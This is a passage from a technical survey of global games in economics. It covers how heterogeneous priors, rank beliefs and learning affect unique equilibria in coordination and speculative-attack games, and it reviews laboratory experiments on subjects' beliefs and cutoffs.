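| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A bias of 0.01 is trivial when signals are typically off by 0.5, but when they are typically off by 0.01, an agent who believes in that bias thinks that most people have lower signals than she does. If agents are wrong about the bias, the attack will differ from what they expect, but this matters less as signals improve, because nearly everyone's signal is then on the same side of the cutoff. The bias moves the threshold but leaves the maximum slope of the S-shaped curve unchanged, so it does not affect the condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium.

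The threshold can move even if only some agents believe in the bias. Izmalkov and Yildiz work out a case in which half of the agents think the others' signals are biased. With c = 1/2 and a perceived bias of one standard deviation, the cutoff is about 0.33 in terms of weakness, midway between 0.5 and 0.16. The agents who see no bias use almost the same cutoff as those who do, because they know that half of the population is more willing to attack.

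Overconfidence instead moves the threshold towards 1/2. Suppose that agents see no bias but each thinks that the others' errors are typically twice as large as hers. Under the same equation, with a cost of c = 0.2, the status quo falls if its strength is below 0.66 instead of 0.8. The marginal agent thinks that θ is very close to her signal and that the others' signals are scattered widely on both sides of it, so she expects about half of the others to attack. At c = 1/2, the threshold is already 1/2 and doesn't move.

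### With a common prior, average optimism is fixed

Marginal agents can also hold different beliefs under a common prior if their payoffs differ. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) studies a project that succeeds if enough people invest, where groups of agents differ in their costs and benefits. Groups with low costs relative to their benefits invest at lower signals. An agent at a low cutoff expects few members of the other groups to invest, while an agent at a high cutoff expects many to.

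A common prior ties these beliefs together. Take two players with different cutoffs, x_1* and x_2*, and no prior information about θ. When player 1's signal is at her cutoff, player 2 invests if x_2 − x_1 is above x_2* − x_1*. When player 2's signal is at his cutoff, player 1 invests if x_2 − x_1 is below x_2* − x_1*. With a common prior, both players use the same distribution for x_2 − x_1, so the probabilities they assign at their cutoffs to the other investing add up to 1. For Ana and Ben with q = 0.8, these probabilities add up to 1.6.

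Sákovics and Steiner prove the equivalence for any number of groups. If we average the marginal agents' beliefs about total participation, weighting each group by its size and its influence on the outcome, we get the uniform distribution for any distribution of errors, any payoffs and any level of noise. In an earlier version, Sákovics and Steiner (2009) call an agent's confidence in the project her sentiment and describe it as a scarce resource that the groups divide among themselves.

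Suppose the project succeeds if participation is at least 1 − θ, so that a high θ again favours those who act. A marginal agent in a group with cost c_g and benefit b_g must believe that the project succeeds with probability c_g/b_g. A uniform belief gives probability θ* to participation above 1 − θ*, so the threshold θ* must equal the weighted average of c_g/b_g.

Sákovics and Steiner derive their advice on subsidies from this. Suppose two equally large and equally influential groups both face a cost of 0.5, and success is worth 1 to members of one group and 2 to members of the other. The threshold is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375. A subsidy of 0.1 per head lowers the threshold to 0.325 if it goes to the group with the smaller benefit, but only to 0.35 if it goes to the other. A planner should therefore subsidise people whose participation matters a lot to others but who gain little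 from others' participation. Their example is the large rent discounts that shopping malls give to department stores, which attract customers for the whole mall but depend less on the customers whom other shops attract.

Dropping the common prior removes the limit on agents' total optimism about participation. In the example with a perceived bias, the status quo at the threshold falls only if 84% of agents attack, and every marginal agent gives this a probability of 0.5. With a common prior, the marginal agents' probabilities would have to average 0.16. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, a planner who makes one group more optimistic about participation makes the other groups less optimistic. In Izmalkov and Yildiz's model, news that made all agents think the others were more optimistic would move the threshold, even if it left their views of θ and their payoffs unchanged.

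### Learning from similar games

These beliefs require each player to think that the other is probably the more optimistic one, which may seem odd. Steiner and Stewart (2008) show in *Contagion through learning* that players can come to behave as if they held such beliefs without reasoning about each other's beliefs.

In their model, two players play the investment game repeatedly, with a new θ each round that both observe exactly. Because the same θ never occurs twice, each player estimates the payoff from investing as a weighted average of what investing would have paid in past rounds, giving weight only to rounds in which θ was close to its current value.

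Investing then spreads to projects with lower θ. Both players eventually invest whenever θ is above 1, because investing is profitable there whatever the other does. When θ is slightly below 1, some of the similar past rounds had θ above 1, and the other player invested in those rounds. Investing therefore looks attractive just below 1 too, and the boundary keeps moving down. Staying out spreads upward from 0 in the same way. If the players rely only on very similar rounds, the two boundaries meet at a single point, regardless of where play began.

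Steiner and Stewart prove that, in the long run, the players behave as if each wrongly believed that her own observation of θ was noisy and correctly believed that the other saw θ exactly. These beliefs do not come from a common prior. The weight a player gives to past rounds with a higher θ than the current one acts as q, and the cutoff is again 1 − q. The cutoff is 0.5 if she weights better and worse projects equally, and 0.2 if better projects get 80% of the weight, perhaps because they are more memorable. Steiner and Stewart's summary of Izmalkov and Yildiz's result misprints the condition for the cutoff as x* + q = 0; it should be x* + q = 1.

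With more than two players, the cutoff can differ from the standard theory's even if the weights are symmetric. Suppose three players must all invest for the project to succeed. Under a common prior, the marginal player thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will invest, so the cutoff is 2/3. In the learning model, the others see the same θ and use the same cutoff, so the marginal player behaves as if both or neither will invest, with equal probability, and the cutoff is 1/2. If only one other investor were needed, the cutoff would be 1/3 under a common prior but still 1/2 under learning.

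Steiner and Stewart also report a version with noisy signals. If the noise is small compared with the range of projects that players treat as similar, the learning outcome remains. If it is large, play settles on the usual common-prior threshold. They also cite Hans Carlsson's simulations of a similar process in which players remember only a fixed number of rounds. Play came close to the long-run outcome within hundreds of rounds, even when it started heavily biased towards one action. That is fast enough for traders who make such choices daily, but not for depositors who live through one or two bank runs.

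### Do free beliefs explain too much?

For any cutoff between 0 and 1 there is a q that produces it, so an economist who can choose q after seeing the data can explain any behaviour outside the dominance regions. Steiner and Stewart note that the same is true of the weights in their model.

Izmalkov and Yildiz reply that the payoffs determine which belief matters, so the economist cannot choose a convenient measure of optimism for each case. In the two-player game, that belief is q, the probability a player assigns to the other player being more optimistic than she is. The economist can learn q by asking players, and the model then gives a definite prediction.

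The reply is convincing for two players. If Ana and Ben both answer 0.8, the model predicts a cutoff of 0.2, and a cutoff of 0.5 would count against it. The model can also be tested without asking the question, by changing the payoffs. If a player who invests alone earns θ − 2 instead of θ − 1, the cutoff becomes 2(1 − q). Players who switch at 0.2 in the original game should switch at 0.4 in the new one, provided their signals come from the same source.

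For large attacks the economist needs more than one number, because q(p) is a function and the relevant p depends on the cutoff she is trying to predict. She can still ask agents a useful question if u = 1 and an attack needs a share equal to the strength of the status quo. The threshold strength is then the share S for which an agent thinks there is a probability c that at least S of the others are more inclined to attack than the agent is. For c = 1/2, this is the agent's median guess of the share who are more inclined to attack. It is unclear whether people have settled views on this question or act on the answers they give. Izmalkov and Yildiz see support for a high q in laboratory experiments where subjects invest more readily than the common-prior theory predicts, but if we infer q from the subjects' cutoffs, those cutoffs can't also be evidence that a high q explains them.

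Experience should also limit how long people can disagree about rank. If Ana and Ben compare signals after each project, they will learn how often each one's signal is higher, and it can't be 80% of the time for both. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people who see the same endless series of signals may still disagree about the state of the world if they are even slightly unsure how the signals relate to it. But in their model people come to agree on how often each signal occurs, and how often one person's signal is higher is the same kind of question. Beliefs with q above 1/2 on both sides are therefore most likely to last where signals stay private, or where people face the situation too rarely to learn, as is true of most speculators in currency crises.

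## How much of the uniqueness result needs a common prior at all?

Ana and Ben's beliefs about each other's signals fit no common prior, yet each has a single rationalizable action at almost every signal. Deleting dominated strategies works for them because it uses only what agents believe when they choose, whether those beliefs came from one shared prior, several different ones or none.

Morris and Shin make this explicit by writing out what an agent must believe if she acts. In the attack game, attacking is rationalizable for her if and only if she gives each of the following statements a probability of at least c:

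1. θ is below 1.
2. The share of agents who give statement 1 a probability of at least c is greater than θ.
3. The share of agents who give statement 2 a probability of at least c is greater than θ.

The list continues indefinitely in the same way. In the first example, which has a flat prior, a cost of 0.4 and signals with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent meets the conditions for the first statement if her signal is below 1.025, for the second if it is below 0.924, and for the third if it is below 0.854. These thresholds are the upper boundaries from the rounds of deletion. A similar list describes the agents for whom refraining is rationalizable.

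An agent's first-order belief is her belief about θ. Her second-order belief is about θ and the others' first-order beliefs, her third-order belief also covers their second-order beliefs, and so on. Game theorists call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy. A prior and a rule for how signals arise are a compact way to generate every agent's hierarchy, but the list above refers only to the hierarchies.

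The endless list also reduces to a single condition. Attacking is rationalizable for an agent if she gives probability c or more to a certain kind of event. Whenever such an event is true, enough agents give it probability c or more to bring down the status quo. In the example, "θ is below 0.6" is such an event, because at θ = 0.6 the agents who give it probability c or more are those with signals below 0.625, and they make up the required 60% of the population. "θ is below 0.7" fails because when θ is just below 0.7, only about 60% of agents give it probability c or more, and bringing down the status quo takes almost 70%.

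### Rank beliefs

To see which hierarchies lead to a single action, take the game in Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*. A continuum of agents choose whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays

s + ϑ − 1,

where s is the state and ϑ is the share of agents who invest. This is the investment game for a large population. Because the payoff is linear, an agent needs only two numbers: her expected state, x, and the share she expects to invest. She invests if they add up to more than 1.

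Her rank belief, R, is the share of the population that she expects to be no more optimistic about s than she is. Suppose that everyone above some cutoff invests. An agent exactly at the cutoff expects a share 1 − R to invest, so she is indifferent if

x = R(x).

This equation has one solution if R is constant or falls as x rises. In Izmalkov and Yildiz's two-player game, for example, R is 1 − q at every signal, so the cutoff is 1 − q. There can be several solutions only if R rises faster than x somewhere.

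Under a common normal prior, R rises with x. In the earlier attack game with three thresholds, the marginal agent expected 4% of the others to have lower signals at the lowest threshold and 96% at the highest. Morris and Shin compare the agent to a student who learns only her own exam score. Her rank belief rises with her score if a high score makes her think she is near the top of the class, but falls if it makes her think the exam was easy and others did even better.

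Rank beliefs can be constant without being uniform, even under a common prior. In an example from the same paper, θ is a whole number and each player receives a different signal close to θ. Suppose there are three players, their signals are θ − 1, θ and θ + 1 in random order, and investing succeeds if at least two invest. If the prior makes each value of θ twice as likely as the one below it, then whatever her signal, a player thinks it is the lowest with probability 4/7, the middle one with probability 2/7 and the highest with probability 1/7.

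Investing is dominant at very high signals. A player just below that range knows that anyone with a higher signal will invest, so she succeeds unless her signal is the highest. She therefore invests if the cost is below 6/7, and the argument repeats at each lower signal as long as θ is sure to be high enough for two investors to succeed. If the cost is above 6/7, a similar argument shows that players stay out at successively higher signals. If all values of θ were equally likely, she would think each rank had probability 1/3, and the critical cost would be 2/3. The outcome is unique in both cases, but at a cost of 0.75 the players invest when the critical cost is 6/7 and stay out when it is 2/3.

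### The theorem and its proof

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), the final version of Morris and Shin's 2007 draft, prove that in games with finitely many players, a player has a unique rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. They argue that this condition drives the selection results in the global games literature. Balbus and colleagues extend the argument to a continuum of agents, for which economists previously had no suitable model of higher-order beliefs. They describe the distribution of beliefs in the population instead of listing individuals.

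In the large game, approximate common certainty of uniform rank beliefs means that, for some small ε, there is a group of agents who all have rank beliefs within ε of 1/2 and who each expect at least a share 1 − ε of the population to belong to the group. Each member therefore expects nearly everyone to expect nearly everyone to belong to it, and so on. Balbus and colleagues prove that if the group is also a closed set, a technical condition, then investing is the only rationalizable action for every member with an expected state above 1/2 + 2ε, and staying out is the only rationalizable action for every member with an expected state below 1/2 − 2ε.

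The proof starts with the group member who has the highest expected state, x̂, among those for whom staying out is rationalizable. Staying out makes sense for her only if it is the better choice when everyone who could stay out does so. This requires x̂ to be no more than the share of people she expects could stay out. They are either members of the group, who are no more optimistic than she is, or outsiders. She expects these members to make up at most her rank belief, 1/2 + ε, and outsiders at most ε. So x̂ can't exceed 1/2 + 2ε, and any member above that level must invest. If ε is 0.05, members with an expected state above 0.6 invest and those below 0.4 stay out. In between, both actions may be rationalizable.

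The argument does not assume a prior, signals or an equilibrium. Balbus and colleagues also show that, in games of this kind, the highest and lowest rationalizable strategies are themselves equilibria. The equilibrium is therefore unique exactly when every agent has a single rationalizable action at every belief she could hold.

However, each agent in the group must expect nearly everyone else to be in it, which is a demanding condition. Suppose that signals are noisy and only agents with estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 have rank beliefs close to 1/2. An agent at 0.7 expects about half of the population to be above her, so she fails the condition. Once she is excluded, the agents just below her fail it too, and so on until the group is empty. The condition does hold if the group includes everyone, as under a flat prior. The proof also works if all agents outside the group have a dominant action,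 because it then never uses their rank beliefs. The proposition in Morris and Shin's 2007 slides accordingly restricts only the rank beliefs of agents without a dominant action.

### Why small noise produces these beliefs

When noise is small, an agent's signal confines θ to a narrow range, over which any smooth prior is nearly flat. Her belief about her rank among the signals is therefore nearly uniform, as it would be under a flat prior. This argument doesn't require a common prior. If Ana's prior slopes up and Ben's slopes down, each is still nearly flat over a range of a few thousandths. But the agents must agree on how the signal errors are distributed, and the players in Izmalkov and Yildiz's model do not.

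Kuhle's model shows how quickly the prior's influence fades. An agent with estimate ψ expects the share of people with lower estimates to be

Φ( α_p(ψ − E[μ]) / √(α_x²/(α_x + α_p) + α_x + α_p²σ_μ²) ).

Take an agent whose estimate is 0.7 when prior means average 0.5 and the prior precision is 4.

| Signal precision α_x | Spread of prior means σ_μ | Rank belief at an estimate of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
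| 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Both disagreement and precise signals bring the rank belief closer to 1/2. With imprecise signals, disagreement also changes the number of equilibria in the game with payoff s + ϑ − 1. Under a common prior, the steepest slope of R is 1.46, so x = R(x) can have several solutions. When σ_μ is 0.4, the steepest slope is 0.82, so the equation can have only one.

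Rank beliefs can determine a unique action in some cases even if they are not close to 1/2 everywhere. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz 2016) models investors who each see the change in their own return but not how much of it is common to everyone. Common shocks have fat tails, so very large ones are not extremely rare, while individual shocks have thin tails. After a moderate shock, an investor thinks that hers is larger than most people's, and both actions may be rationalizable. After a huge shock, she attributes almost all of it to the common part, and her rank belief is again close to 1/2. Only the risk-dominant action is then rationalizable, so a sudden fall in returns can set off a crisis at a level that would be safe if returns had reached it gradually.

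### Bounds when there may be several rationalizable actions

Mathevet derives an upper bound on the distance between the highest and lowest rationalizable strategies in a model where players need not share a prior or even update by Bayes' rule. Finitely many players choose among ordered actions, and each cares about a summary of what the others do. The bound depends on two measures of a player's confidence. The first is how much she raises her estimate of θ when her signal rises. The second is how much less action she expects from the others if they become more reluctant to act and her own signal rises by the same amount.

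In the two-player investment game, suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the signal noise has one of 0.1. If Ben's cutoff and Ana's signal both rise by 0.1, Ana's estimate of θ rises by 0.096. She expects Ben's signal to be 0.096 higher too, which almost offsets his higher cutoff, so the chance she gives to his investing falls by at most 0.011. She is therefore keener to invest than before, so two symmetric equilibria cannot have cutoffs 0.1 apart. Both effects grow in proportion to the gap between cutoffs, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium. If the signal noise has a standard deviation of 1, her estimate rises by only 0.02, while the chance that Ben invests may fall by up to 0.029. Two cutoffs can then both be equilibria.

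Mathevet also gives a lower bound on how far behaviour shifts when players become more optimistic. Suppose both players' prior means rise by 0.1. If each player puts half the weight on her signal, her estimate rises by 0.05 at every signal, so she needs a signal 0.1 lower to be indifferent again. The other player's cutoff falls too, so the total fall is more than 0.1. With a weight of 0.96 on signals, the minimum fall is about 0.004.

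The bounds depend on how precise players believe their information is, whether or not they are right. Overreacting to new information therefore favours a unique outcome, while relying too heavily on a prior favours several outcomes. Balbus and colleagues note that Mathevet needs types with a natural order, which their own results don't require.

### Small changes in beliefs can select either action

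The theorem concerns agents whose rank beliefs are nearly uniform. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) examines what happens if we know only finitely many levels of a player's belief hierarchy. It illustrates the problem with a version of Rubinstein's (1989) e-mail game.

Ana and Ben play the investment game, in which investing pays θ, less 1 if the other player stays out. Ana sees θ, which is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. If it is 0.4, her computer sends Ben a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player knows how many messages their own computer has sent.

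If θ is −0.4, Ana stays out. If Ben gets no message, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4, so he stays out too. If Ana knows that θ is 0.4 but gets no reply, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Ben never got her message and is staying out. Her expected payoff from investing is then at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so she stays out. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

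If 1.2 replaces −0.4 and everything else stays the same, Ana invests when she sees 1.2. Ben, if he gets no message, thinks she has probably seen 1.2, so he invests too. If Ana sees 0.4 and gets no reply, she thinks that Ben invests with probability at least 2/3. Her expected payoff from investing is then at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive, so she invests. Repeating the argument shows that both players invest after any number of messages. After a thousand messages, a player in either version knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about a thousand levels, but the only rationalizable action is to stay out in the original version and to invest in the new one.

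Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general, assuming that each action is dominant for some possible payoffs. For any action that is rationalizable in a finite model, they show that some belief hierarchies arbitrarily close to the original ones, up to any chosen level, make it the only rationalizable action, and that it remains so after further small changes. Yildiz's *Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions* adds that these nearby hierarchies can come from a finite model with a common prior. It also shows that almost all hierarchies, in a topological sense, have a unique rationalizable action. Uniqueness is therefore the normal case with or without a common prior, but it is difficult to know which action will be the unique one.

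The e-mail stories differ from a global game because of the players' rank beliefs. Whatever number of messages a player has seen, she thinks with probability 2/3, rather than 1/2, that the other has seen fewer and so is closer to the case in which Ana has a dominant action. For investing to spread at θ = 0.4, this probability must be above 0.6, so messages must get lost more than a third of the time. If messages are rarely lost, the probability is close to 1/2 and only staying out, the risk-dominant action, can spread.

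Balbus and colleagues find the same pattern in a large population. Agents sit around a circle, and a signal that a risky action could pay off travels around it until it stops at a random moment. The risky action is worthwhile only if an agent expects more than half of the others to take it. Whoever would be the first to take it expects fewer than half to do so, 42% if the signal lasts one lap on average and 49% if it lasts ten. So if agents who hear nothing play safe, everyone plays safe.

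### A common prior leaves finite levels of belief almost free

Both e-mail stories have a common prior, so assuming one doesn't settle which action is played. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that the assumption puts little restriction on the answers people could give if we asked about their beliefs at a given moment. Suppose players have finite models and agree about which states are possible, but may disagree about how likely they are. Then for any number N, there is a model with a common prior in which the players hold the same beliefs up to level N as in the original model.

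In Lipman's example, an asset owned by player 1 is worth either 1 or 2. Player 1 assigns probability 2/3 to it being worth 1, player 2 assigns probability 1/3, and neither has any information. All of this is common knowledge. Both would be happy to trade at 1.5.

A model with a common prior can match the first three levels of beliefs by replacing the players' different priors with different information. It has 16 equally likely states, eight in which the asset is worth 1 and eight in which it is worth 2. The states are grouped into five bundles for player 1. Four bundles each contain two states of value 1 and one of value 2, and the fifth contains the remaining four states of value 2. She learns only which bundle contains the true state, so she gives a value of 1 probability 2/3 in the first four bundles and is certain that the asset is worth 2 in the fifth. Player 2's bundles are the same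 with the two values swapped. In a few states, both players have the original beliefs, know that the other has them, and know that the other knows.

The match fails only at higher levels, where someone considers it possible that someone considers it possible that a player is in the last bundle. Doubling the number of states moves the failure one level further away but never removes it, because matching every level would need infinitely many equally likely states. A complete hierarchy therefore reveals whether a common prior could have produced it, but no finite part of it does, as long as the players agree about what is possible.

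The beliefs match at particular states, but the models as a whole are far apart. However many states we use, player 1 has a one in four chance of ending up in the last bundle, where she is certain of something, whereas in the original model she is never certain of anything. So a common prior mainly restricts how often each set of beliefs occurs across states.

### Which equilibria survive small doubts about payoffs

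Whether the common prior matters for predictions therefore depends on what counts as a small change. Weinstein and Yildiz compare players' beliefs at the moment of choice, but Kajii and Morris (1997) require the original payoffs to be very likely before anyone learns anything. The second e-mail story does not meet this requirement, because θ is 0.4 only half of the time.

Suppose θ is 0.4, but there is a 1% chance that Ana has a private reason to invest whatever Ben does. For investing to spread from the state where she has this reason, each player must assign probability at least 0.6 to the state one step closer to it. Under a common prior, each state along the chain can then be at most two-thirds as likely as the one before. The later states have a total probability of at most 1% × (2/3 + 4/9 + ...) = 2%, so this chain forces investment at most 3% of the time. If Ana's private reason is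 to stay out instead, each player needs to assign a probability of only 0.4 to the state one step closer. States can then become more likely along the chain, and staying out can spread to all of them. Kajii and Morris proved that, under a common prior, the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games like this one is robust to small doubts about payoffs.

In *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* (2005, published 2010), Oyama and Tercieux allow each player to have a different prior. Each prior must still give a probability close to 1 to the event that the players know the payoffs, know that they know them, and so on up to a high level. They find that, for almost all games, an equilibrium is robust if and only if it is the only rationalizable outcome, so neither equilibrium of a coordination game is robust.

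A chain of 600 states, numbered 0 to 599, shows why. Ana has her private reason to invest in state 0 and knows when she is there. Otherwise she can't tell state 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while Ben can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Each player gives the lower-numbered state in a pair probability 2/3. Investing therefore spreads from state 0 to all the others.

With a common prior, each state would be half as likely as the one before, and state 0 would have a probability of about 1/2. With separate priors, Ben can consider all his 300 pairs equally likely, and Ana can do the same with hers. Ben then gives state 0 a probability of about 0.2%, and Ana's can be just as small. Both are nearly certain that payoffs are ordinary, yet both always invest, or always stay out if Ana's private reason is to stay out. Each thinks the other is probably closer to the odd case, much as each thought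 the other was probably more optimistic.

The choice between the two tests depends on the question. Assuming a common prior does not help someone predict what traders will do today from partial knowledge of their current beliefs, because, as Oyama and Tercieux point out, Lipman's result implies that the assumption leaves the set of robust predictions unchanged. It does help someone who wants to know how such traders behave on average over many occasions. Weinstein and Yildiz consider the first situation more common, because there was often no earlier stage at which people all held beliefs without information.

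A unique action needs rank beliefs that vary little from one agent to the next, which is possible without a common prior. Whether agents choose the risk-dominant action, and keep choosing it when payoffs are slightly uncertain, depends on rank beliefs being near 1/2 or on a common prior that limits how often lopsided beliefs can occur. Oyama and Tercieux show in a companion paper that this limit weakens gradually as priors diverge. In the chain above, investing can spread from a rare case to all states only if the players' probabilities for some states differ by a factor of at least (1 − θ)/θ, which is 1.5 when θ is 0.4 and 9 when θ is 0.1. The prediction that players will stay out therefore holds despite considerable disagreement when θ is 0.1. But when θ is 0.45, it can fail if one player gives a state a probability of 5% and the other 6.2%.

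## What do experiments and surveys show about people's beliefs?

In laboratory experiments on global games, the experimenters tell all subjects how the computer draws the state of the world, so subjects should share a prior and σ_μ should be zero. These experiments can show whether people who share a prior behave as the common-prior theory predicts, and what they believe about each other, but evidence on how much people's priors differ has to come from surveys.

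### Fifteen players and one known prior

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned Morris and Shin's currency model into a laboratory game. The working-paper version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), covers 25 sessions of 15 students. In each session, the students made 160 choices between a safe option and a risky one, which stood for attacking the currency. The computer drew a state Y uniformly between 10 and 90. Y measures the currency's weakness, so a higher Y favours attackers, whereas a higher θ makes an attack less likely to succeed.

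The safe option paid 20 or 50 points. The risky option paid Y points if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z of the 15 players chose it, and nothing otherwise, where Z was 60 or 100. When Y was 50, for example, the risky option paid only if at least eight players chose it with Z at 60, or at least five with Z at 100. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y.

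Among students new to the game, 92% of strategies fitted a sensible cutoff rule, with the safe action chosen below some number, the risky action above it, and no dominated choices. This share did not differ significantly between sessions with public and private information, although with public information the theory also allows equilibria without cutoffs. The table compares the average estimated cutoffs with the theoretical ones. For the public sessions, the theoretical cutoff is the global-game solution, in which a player treats every number of other attackers as equally likely.

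| Safe payoff | Attackers needed at Y = 50 | Private signals: theory | Private signals: observed | Public state: theory | Public state: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the theory predicts behavior well when the safe option pays 20. When it pays 50, the students attack at states 6 to 9 points lower than predicted. In the public sessions, they attack more readily than predicted in all four cases. The theory is better at predicting the effects of changes in payoffs. Cutoffs rise, as it predicts, when the safe option pays more or the attack needs more players.

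Cutoffs varied across sessions about as much with public information as with private signals, even though any cutoff over a wide range can be an equilibrium when the state is common knowledge. In 24 of the 26 public treatments, one state cleanly separated the failed attacks from the successful ones, compared with 9 of the 24 private treatments. Behaviour therefore need not be erratic when the uniqueness condition fails, at least among similar students playing repeatedly.

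We can infer what some of these students believed from their cutoffs. In the public sessions in the last row, a risk-neutral player who switches at 52.6 must think the attack has a 95% chance of success, because 50/52.6 is 0.95. At that state she needs six of the other 14 to join. If she thought every number from 0 to 14 equally likely, she would put the chance at 60%, and she would not attack until the state reached 64. Heinemann and colleagues find that the public cutoffs fit a player who expects each of the others to attack with probability 2/3. They chose this figure after seeing the data, and no single probability fits the private sessions.

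### Better signals, lower cutoffs

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the precision of the signals and, in some sessions, asked subjects what they believed. Their 202 subjects played in pairs for 50 rounds. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. The risky action cost 18 and returned θ if it succeeded. It succeeded if θ was above 100, or if θ was above 0 and both players took it.

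If both players know θ, acting together is efficient whenever θ is above 18, the cost of acting. The risk-dominant cutoff is 36, because a player who gives her partner a 50% chance of acting needs a return of twice the cost. With noisy signals the theoretical cutoff is lower, because the prior mean of 50 is high relative to the cost and subjects should rely on it more when their signals are poor.

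| Standard deviation of signals | Theory | Observed, no questions about beliefs | Observed, with questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In the theory, better signals raise the cutoff towards 36, but among subjects who were asked about their beliefs, better signals lowered it steadily towards 18. Among subjects who were not asked, cutoffs were lowest with the best signals and did not differ significantly between the other two levels of signal precision. When subjects knew θ exactly, over 77% of them used the efficient cutoff. With the most precise signals, subjects earned 34.5 points on average, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned in equilibrium.

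Szkup and Trevino paid subjects for accurately reporting their best guess of θ after seeing their signal and, after choosing an action, the probability that their partner had taken the risky one. The guesses about θ were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. With the most precise signals, subjects gave their signal an average weight of 0.98, and the correct weight is 0.99. With the least precise signals, they gave it 0.93 instead of 0.86. Ignoring the prior would raise the theoretical cutoff in that treatment only from 18.7 to 24.7, far below the observed 40.7.

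The beliefs about partners departed much further from the theory. Subjects with precise signals gave their partner a higher chance of acting than the equilibrium implies, and those with poor signals gave a lower one. Szkup and Trevino build this into the model as a sentiment, α. Each player believes that the other acts as if his signal were α standard deviations of the noise higher than it is. As the noise vanishes, the cutoff becomes

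18/Φ(α/√2).

The cutoff is 36 when α = 0. A cutoff of 27.6 requires an α of about 0.55, and a cutoff of 19.2 requires an α of about 2.1. The term Φ(α/√2), which corresponds to Izmalkov and Yildiz's q, is 0.65 at the first of these two cutoffs and 0.94 at the second.

However, these numbers are not evidence that the subjects disagreed about their signals the way Izmalkov and Yildiz's players do. Those players cannot both be right, whereas the subjects' reported beliefs, though optimistic compared with the equilibrium, were close to the actual frequency with which their partners acted. Szkup and Trevino also group the signals into intervals 10 points wide. With a noise of 1 point, the interval containing the cutoff mixes marginal players with others well above or below it, so the grouped data do not show what the marginal player believes.

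A low cutoff could also last because it rarely reduces subjects' earnings. Suppose both players use a cutoff of 19.2 and the noise is 1. A player with a signal just above 19.2 has only about an even chance that her partner acts, so she should stay out, as she should with any signal up to about 20.8. But such signals come up only about once in 100 rounds, and a session lasts 50. Subjects therefore had little chance to learn that the cutoff was slightly too low, and little reason to raise it step by step towards 36.

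Szkup and Trevino also ran sessions in which subjects changed partners every round, to check whether playing with the same partner throughout had made it easier to coordinate on the efficient cutoff. With precise signals, they again found cutoffs close to the efficient one.

### Risk, limited reasoning and the pull of higher payoffs

Risk aversion raises cutoffs, so it cannot on its own explain why they are low. Risk preferences would fit Szkup and Trevino's data only if subjects were moderately risk-averse when signals are poor and strongly risk-loving when they know θ. Stakes also matter. In *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann reports a session with private signals in which one chosen decision paid a euro per point. The average cutoff was about 56 when the safe option paid 20, compared with about 42 in ordinary sessions. This is only one session, but it suggests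 that students playing for small sums may attack more readily than speculators with a lot to lose.

Limited reasoning is harder to rule out. In level-k models, the lowest-level players choose at random, and players at each higher level respond to those one level below. Szkup and Trevino note that Kneeland (2016) found that such a model fits the data of Heinemann and colleagues better than equilibrium does. But the model can explain how cutoffs change with signal precision only if even the random players' choices depend on that precision, which is hard to justify.

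Subjects may also drift towards whatever pays them more. Heinemann suggests this explains the results of two 40-round sessions with private signals and a safe payoff of 50. The average cutoffs were 60 and 56 instead of the predicted 66, even though deleting dominated strategies leaves only one outcome. Subjects who attack more readily than predicted all gain if enough others do the same.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, separated attitudes to risk from beliefs about others. Subjects chose between a safe amount, from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid €15 only if enough members of their group also gave up the safe amount. They also chose between safe amounts and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of €15. Subjects learned no results until the end. The lottery choices show how much a subject dislikes risk, and the difference between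 the two sets of choices shows how likely she thinks the group is to succeed.

Subjects who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the coordination game. Most of them underestimated the chance of success when a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two-thirds or all had to. This game has no hidden state, so these beliefs can't come from a prior over θ. People hold differing and often mistaken views about what others will do even when the payoffs are common knowledge. If these views affect behaviour in an attack, an economist who infers priors from actions will misjudge how much people disagree about θ.

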